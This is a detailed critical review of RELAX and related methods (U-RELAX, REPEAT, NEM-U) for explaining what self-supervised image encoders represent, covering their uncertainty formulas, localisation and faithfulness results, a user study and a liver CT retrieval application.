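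If uncertainty is high where importance is low, U-RELAX has roughly the same effect as deleting the least important half of the map, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. The paper doesn't compare U-RELAX with this simpler filter, so the gains in faithfulness can't be credited to uncertainty.

### REPEAT and the certainty of importance

The REPEAT paper criticises RELAX with an example. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score is above 2, and one pixel scores 5.6 ± 0.1 while another scores 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX would classify the second pixel as uncertain because its score varies more, but even its lowest plausible score is well above 2, so a user can be sure that both pixels are important.

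REPEAT therefore treats importance as a yes-or-no question. It runs RELAX ten times with new masks and, in each run, marks the pixels whose scores are at least the mean of that map. A pixel marked in every run is certainly important, one never marked is certainly unimportant, and one marked in only some runs is uncertain. The authors also tried three other ways to set the threshold, but the mean worked slightly better.

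The final importance *p* also takes account of the size of the scores. With *K* runs, *I*<sub>*k*</sub> equal to 1 if run *k* marks the pixel and 0 otherwise, *R*<sub>*k*</sub> the pixel's score in that run and *A*<sub>*k*</sub> the highest score in the map:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_k\,\frac{R_k}{A_k}, \qquad U = p(1-p)$$

The second formula is the variance of a yes-or-no variable. It is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5.

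In the four-cell example, the mean score is 0.7. The object scores 1.0 in every run, and with 1,000 masks the background cells stay close to 0.6. REPEAT would therefore give all four cells an uncertainty of 0, while RELAX gives the background 0.16. REPEAT's answer is more sensible for someone who wants to know which cells matter.

However, weighting by *R*<sub>*k*</sub>/*A*<sub>*k*</sub> can give the maximum uncertainty to pixels that are above the threshold in every run. If the highest score in the paper's own example were 11.2, both pixels would have a *p* of about 0.5 and REPEAT would give them the maximum uncertainty, the opposite of what the example was meant to achieve. This matters little for RELAX maps like the one with scores between 0.79 and 0.81, where every weight is at least 0.97, but it could matter for other importance methods whose scores vary more.

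REPEAT's uncertainty also depends on the number of masks. Its ten runs differ only because each uses a finite random sample of masks. With unlimited masks, all ten maps would be identical and no pixel would cross the threshold from one run to another. REPEAT's uncertainty is therefore sampling error, limited to errors large enough to change whether a pixel counts as important. Using 1,000 masks per run instead of 3,000 makes more pixels uncertain, and the ten runs still raise the total to 10,000 masks per image.

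Neither method estimates how the map would change if the photograph were slightly noisier or the encoder's weights slightly different. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) studies this for classification and regression models, and finds that explanation methods often fail to propagate such uncertainties reliably. The UiT group's earlier work with Dropout and ensembles came closer to addressing this question, because it varied the network itself.

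### Tests of the uncertainty maps

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps of RELAX and REPEAT on 1,000 images per dataset, using a ResNet-50 and a ViT. Both encoders were trained with labels, so these tests don't cover self-supervised encoders.

The first test, a sanity check, compared a trained encoder with one with random weights. The random encoder should give a more disorderly uncertainty map, which would make the score positive. For the ResNet-50 on VOC, RELAX scored −0.08 and REPEAT scored 0.48. Three gradient methods scored lower than RELAX, from −0.16 to −0.23. The check was designed for importance maps, and RELAX failed it only narrowly, but its uncertainty should still have been more disorderly for an encoder that had learned nothing.

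Next, the researchers mixed ordinary photographs with satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, which they expected to produce more uncertainty. They combined each image's uncertainties into one number, used a statistical model to split the numbers into two groups, and treated the group with the higher mean as the unfamiliar images. They scored the result by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image ranks above a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

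| Unfamiliar images, mixed with VOC photographs | Encoder | RELAX | REPEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | ResNet-50 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Satellite images | ViT | 0.000 | 0.973 |
| Clothes | ResNet-50 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Clothes | ViT | 0.000 | 0.001 |

An AUROC of 0.000 means that RELAX separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Its uncertainty was lower for the satellite images than for the photographs. This can happen because RELAX's uncertainty depends on how much masking changes the similarity. If hiding the object in the four-cell example reduced the similarity only to 0.9, the background's uncertainty would fall from 0.16 to 0.0025. RELAX would therefore give a very low uncertainty to an unfamiliar image whose representation barely changes under masking.

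REPEAT failed in the same way on pictures of clothes with the ViT. The authors suggest that this is because the black background takes up much of each picture after they enlarge it from 28×28 to 224×224 pixels. The ViT confidently treats this background as unimportant, so total uncertainty is low even though the picture is unfamiliar.

The pattern was the same with COCO photographs in place of VOC, and RELAX never scored above 0.009. A detector that treated low RELAX uncertainty as the warning sign would therefore have worked in all eight comparisons, including the two in which REPEAT failed. Nobody would have known beforehand to interpret the uncertainty in reverse, and two unfamiliar datasets are too few to show that the reversal holds in general. But the test suggests that RELAX's uncertainty does contain information, even though it doesn't mean what users would expect.

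REPEAT's success doesn't depend on RELAX. It scored at least 0.999 on the satellite images with both encoders when it used Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, instead of RELAX.

The last test concerned poisoned data, images that an attacker has subtly altered to spoil the training of a self-supervised encoder. The researchers mixed poisoned CIFAR-10 images prepared by He, Zha and Katabi with clean ones and tried to find the poisoned ones before any training. The share of poisoned images ranged from 10% to 90%. REPEAT's uncertainty detected them with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87, while its importance scores reached only 0.56 to 0.62.

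In one example, the importance maps for the clean and poisoned copies of a bird photograph look much the same, but the uncertainty map of the poisoned copy shows the attacker's pattern. The authors think that masking disrupts the pattern, so the affected pixels alternate between important and unimportant. This result supports the claim that REPEAT's uncertainty contains information that its importance map lacks. The experiment doesn't include RELAX's uncertainty, so it can't show whether REPEAT is the better detector.

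## How well the importance maps hold up in tests

RELAX's importance maps fall on the objects in photographs more often than the gradient maps tested in the paper. It is less certain that they show what an encoder uses. In a later, more direct test of this by a team including two RELAX authors, RELAX scored below a gradient method.

### The 2023 experiments

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the label-trained, SimCLR and SwAV versions of the ResNet-50. They measured localisation on 1,000 photographs each from VOC and COCO, and faithfulness on 1,000 from ImageNet. The baselines were the plain gradient and the paper's four other gradient methods, all built on the same equal-weight average.

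The researchers ran each test three times with new masks but the same photographs. RELAX's scores typically varied by half a percentage point or less, so 3,000 masks are enough for a stable result. The scores would vary more with different photographs, since a pointing-game score of 85% on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

The table gives pointing-game scores on VOC, in per cent. The last two rows are the transformer encoders from the appendix.

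| Encoder | RELAX | Plain gradient | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ResNet-50 | 86.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 (Guided Backpropagation) |
| SimCLR | 85.2 | 75.9 | 75.9 (plain gradient, SmoothGrad) |
| SwAV | 84.7 | 76.3 | 76.4 (SmoothGrad) |
| ViT | 85.2 | 46.2 | 65.2 (integrated gradients) |
| MAE | 74.9 | 28.3 | 63.3 (Grad-CAM) |

RELAX also beat every baseline on COCO and on two other localisation measures. One of these, relevance rank, takes as many top-scoring pixels as the marked objects cover and gives the share that lie on those objects. For the label-trained ResNet-50 on VOC, RELAX scored 70.2% on this measure, and Grad-CAM, the best baseline, scored 60.2%.

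RELAX's lead is largest for the transformers, mainly because the gradient methods do badly on them. RELAX's pointing-game score is 1.4 points lower on the label-trained ViT than on the label-trained ResNet-50, while the plain gradient's score is 36.6 points lower.

The paper doesn't report how a random map would score. Such a map's relevance rank would equal the share of the photograph that the marked objects cover, which can be large because the researchers merged all the objects into one area. They also didn't test a map that always points to the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject.

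### Objects and background

Localisation scores are based on the assumption that a good representation depends on the objects people have marked. If an encoder represented boats mostly by the water around them, the pointing game would count a correct map, red on the water, as a miss and an incorrect map, red on the boat, as a hit.

In a photograph of a bird, RELAX's map for the hand-designed HOG features puts little weight on the bird and more on an iron rod and a tree. Wickstrøm and colleagues accept this map as correct and use it to explain why HOG performs worse than neural networks. The same map would probably do badly in a localisation test, which measures how well a map matches the object's location.

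The RELAX paper treats both localisation and faithfulness as stand-ins for human judgement. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, instead class the pointing game as a measure of "coherence", or agreement with human annotations, and measure faithfulness separately. In their experiments with Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, replacing ordinary classification training with a contrastive method that uses labels reduced the faithfulness error from 0.17 to 0.10 but raised the pointing-game score only from 0.84 to 0.85. They caution that the contrastive network may simply be more robust to the damaged images used in the faithfulness test.

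### Faithfulness to which network?

The 2023 paper measures faithfulness with a test called monotonicity. For each part of the image, the test estimates how uncertain a classifier's prediction becomes without that part. The score is the correlation, as a percentage, between this uncertainty and the map's importance values.

With AlexNet as the classifier, plain RELAX beat Grad-CAM, the strongest baseline, by 20.2 to 18.6 for SimCLR and by 21.3 to 18.5 for SwAV, but lost by 18.3 to 19.6 for the label-trained encoder. In that case only U-RELAX beat the baselines, although Wickstrøm and colleagues write that their method outperforms them "across all scores". The exception disappears with VGG13 as the classifier, where plain RELAX beat Grad-CAM by 24.0 to 19.2 on the same encoder.

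This dependence is a problem for the whole test, because neither AlexNet nor VGG13 is the encoder that the map explains. The score for a SimCLR map measures whether the pixels important for SimCLR are also important for a separate classifier trained with labels. If the two networks use different parts of the picture, a correct map gets a low score. The choice of classifier also affects which encoder appears to have the best maps. Among the three ResNet-50s, plain RELAX scores highest on SwAV with AlexNet and on SimCLR with VGG13.

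The paper concludes that labels give an encoder additional useful information, since the label-trained encoder scored highest. It did score highest on localisation, although its lead on the VOC pointing game is only about two points. On monotonicity with AlexNet, however, plain RELAX scores lowest on the label-trained encoder.

### The user study

Wickstrøm and colleagues also showed ten VOC photographs to 13 people, some of whom knew about machine learning. Each photograph came with six maps in random order, and each participant picked one per photograph. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, the plain gradient 9, Guided Backpropagation 8 and SmoothGrad 4. The sixth map was random noise, included to catch careless answers, and it got one vote.

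Participants were instructed to choose the map that agreed most "with how you would explain the important content in the given image". They compared the maps with their own view of the image and could not know what the encoder had used, so their votes show that RELAX maps look sensible to people, but not that they are correct. A program that outlined the main object without using the encoder could have won the vote.

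The study also left out Grad-CAM, the strongest baseline on monotonicity. Some participants said they preferred RELAX because it covers whole objects, while the gradient maps trace edges. Like RELAX, Grad-CAM produces smooth patches rather than edges, so some participants who voted for RELAX might have chosen Grad-CAM instead.

The authors acknowledge that they could have used more images, more participants and other datasets. Participants had to choose exactly one map, even when they would have preferred none or several, and some disagreed with most of the maps they saw. Most participants came from one country and a narrow age range, and the authors didn't control which screens participants used. The authors don't list the wording of the question as a limitation.

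### What users have learned from the maps

The paper's comparisons between encoders rest on individual photographs. In one, SimCLR puts little weight on the second bird, and in another, only SwAV's map highlights both a person and a car. A simple check would be to hide just the second bird and measure how far each encoder's vector moves. The paper doesn't report such a check, so these differences are best treated as hypotheses.

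The researchers also applied RELAX to multi-view clustering, which groups items using several versions of each one. The system they studied, Completer, has a separate encoder for each version, joins the vectors end to end and runs k-means on the result. They took a handwritten digit and a noisy copy, masked each separately and measured the change in the joint vector. The maps showed that both versions influenced the joint vector, even though one was noisier. This isn't surprising, since the joint vector contains the output of both encoders. It would be more useful to know how much each version contributes to the clustering.

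The most practical application of RELAX so far is in medicine. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that searches a database for CT slices similar to a given slice of the liver. A doctor could use it to look up how similar patients were diagnosed, or to find the matching slice in a patient's earlier scan. The researchers took a ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet and retrained it on unlabeled CT slices. During retraining, they showed it each slice with two brightness ranges, one of which removes most tissue other than the liver and a few other organs.

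Before retraining, two of the five results for one query contained no liver, and the RELAX maps highlighted the spine and ribs. The researchers suggest that an encoder trained only on photographs responds to the hard edges of bone. After retraining, the maps in one example highlighted the liver. In another, all five results contained the liver, but the maps highlighted the kidneys, which often appear in the same slices as the liver and have a similar brightness.

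The kidney example is a good argument for explaining representations, because that query would get a perfect retrieval score. If the map is right, the system might fail on slices that show the liver without the kidneys. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the kidneys and repeating the search, but they don't report doing so.

Relevance rank measures how much of the maps' highest-scoring area lies on the liver. On a public dataset, self-supervised retraining with the special brightness ranges raised this share from 5.0% to 16.2%, compared with 13.6% for standard self-supervised retraining. Both retrained figures varied by about three points between training runs, and on scans from the University Hospital of North Norway both methods scored 17.5%. Retraining therefore seems to shift the maps towards the liver, but there is little evidence that the special brightness ranges add to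 the effect.

The 2023 paper uses localisation to evaluate the maps, while the liver study uses it to evaluate the encoder. A low score can come from a bad map or from an encoder that relies on the wrong part of the image, so testing either one this way means assuming the other is sound.

RELAX may also not be the best tool for image search, because its map shows everything that shapes one slice's vector, whether or not it contributed to the match. Dong's earlier method for explaining similarity scores would have shown which regions made a result match the query, and it needs only an encoder and two images. Wickstrøm and colleagues cite Dong's method and Plummer's, but nevertheless say that such methods don't apply when only the encoder is available.

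### Retests by the same group

Wickstrøm and colleagues retested the importance maps in an appendix to the REPEAT paper, using the same ResNet-50 and ViT as for the uncertainty maps. They adapted the gradient methods with Label-Free Feature Importance instead of the earlier equal-weight average. On VOC with the ResNet-50, RELAX and Guided Backpropagation both scored 0.86 for localisation, although Guided Backpropagation had trailed RELAX on every localisation measure in 2023. RELAX's original lead on this encoder may therefore have come partly from how the baselines were built. With the ViT, RELAX stayed well ahead, at 0.85 against 0.55 for integrated gradients.

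RELAX also had the best robustness score, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly (lower is better). On VOC with the ResNet-50, it scored 0.01, and the next best method scored 0.15. However, RELAX's complexity was 10.82, again about the maximum, so the raw map is nearly flat. A map whose scores all lie close together has little room to change, which probably accounts for much of the robustness. REPEAT, which sets the lower scores to zero, had a robustness score of 0.22.

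A nearly flat map can still rank the pixels correctly. Flatness matters more when someone uses the scores themselves, for example to calculate what share of the total importance lies on an object.

### A faster alternative

*Finding NEM-U* (ICML 2024), whose six authors include Wickstrøm and Jenssen, trains a second network to predict one good mask for each image instead of testing thousands. This network learns to cover as much of the image as possible while keeping the representation close to the original. It takes the outputs of the encoder's intermediate layers as input and leaves the encoder unchanged.

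The table compares the methods on the label-trained ResNet-50. The first three measures use VOC, and monotonicity uses ImageNet. The times are averages over several encoders.

| Measure | RELAX | NEM-U | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank (higher is better) | 0.719 | 0.691 | 0.567 |
| Relevance mass (higher is better) | 0.599 | 0.823 | 0.569 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 10.63 | 9.39 | 10.25 |
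| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.463 | 0.568 | 0.512 |
| Seconds per image | 2.048 | 0.002 | 0.072 |

RELAX had the best relevance rank for all four encoders on both datasets. NEM-U ranks pixels less well because it mostly sorts them into important and unimportant. But NEM-U always had the best relevance mass, the share of total importance that lies on marked objects, because RELAX spreads some importance over the whole picture. Once trained, NEM-U is also about 1,000 times faster than RELAX.

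The researchers rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before measuring complexity, which removes the flatness caused by RELAX's high minimum score. RELAX's maps were still the most spread out. Their entropy of 10.63 is equivalent to spreading importance evenly over about 41,000 of the 50,176 pixels, compared with about 12,000 for NEM-U.

The monotonicity result matters most for faithfulness. *Finding NEM-U* explains the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 classifier and scores the maps with that same classifier, which avoids the mismatch in the 2023 test. RELAX scored below integrated gradients, which it had beaten easily in 2023, and U-RELAX scored lower still at 0.441. The test uses only one encoder and 1,000 images, and treats a map of the whole representation as an explanation of a single class. It is still a better test than the 2023 one, and RELAX showed no advantage in it over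 the stronger gradient methods.

Another test in the same appendix does not use the classifier. It multiplies the image by a map, encodes the result and measures the cosine similarity to the original representation. For the label-trained encoder on VOC, U-RELAX maps with an average value of 0.20 gave a similarity of 0.90, while keeping a random half of the pixels gave 0.70. This is direct evidence that the regions U-RELAX keeps matter to the encoder's representation, although scattered pixels are a weak baseline. A compact patch from the centre of the photograph would have been a stronger one.

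The results for SwAV call for some caution. On VOC, NEM-U's masks preserved a similarity of 0.90, but the inverted masks, which keep the regions NEM-U scores as unimportant, preserved 0.95. The inverted masks let through more than three times as much of the picture, and partial masks only dim an object. Still, an encoder's vector can evidently stay much the same when the supposedly important regions are masked.

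### Trouble with smooth masks

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) later trained a masking network, Ra-NEM, directly on a common test of faithfulness. The test restores a blurred image pixel by pixel, starting with the most important, and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers. It then deletes pixels from the original image in the same order and tracks how quickly confidence falls. Training Ra-NEM for a ResNet-50 took 700 seconds, about as long as RELAX would need to explain 340 images at the speed measured in 2024.

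Ra-NEM got the best average score, as expected of a method trained on the test. RISE's scores are more relevant to RELAX, which uses the same masks. RISE ranked first of nine methods on VGG16 and second on the ResNet-50. It scored 0.336 on the ViT, against 0.456 for integrated gradients, and 0.253 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, against 0.332.

Møller and colleagues think the smooth masks are the cause. RISE's maps tend to be round and smeared, which may suit older convolutional networks but not networks that process an image in patches. If they are right, RELAX's maps for transformers probably have the same fault. The localisation tests wouldn't detect it, since a round area in the middle of an object scores well. RELAX beat the baselines on monotonicity for the ViT in 2023, by 17.7 to 14.6, but that test used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to compute the scores.
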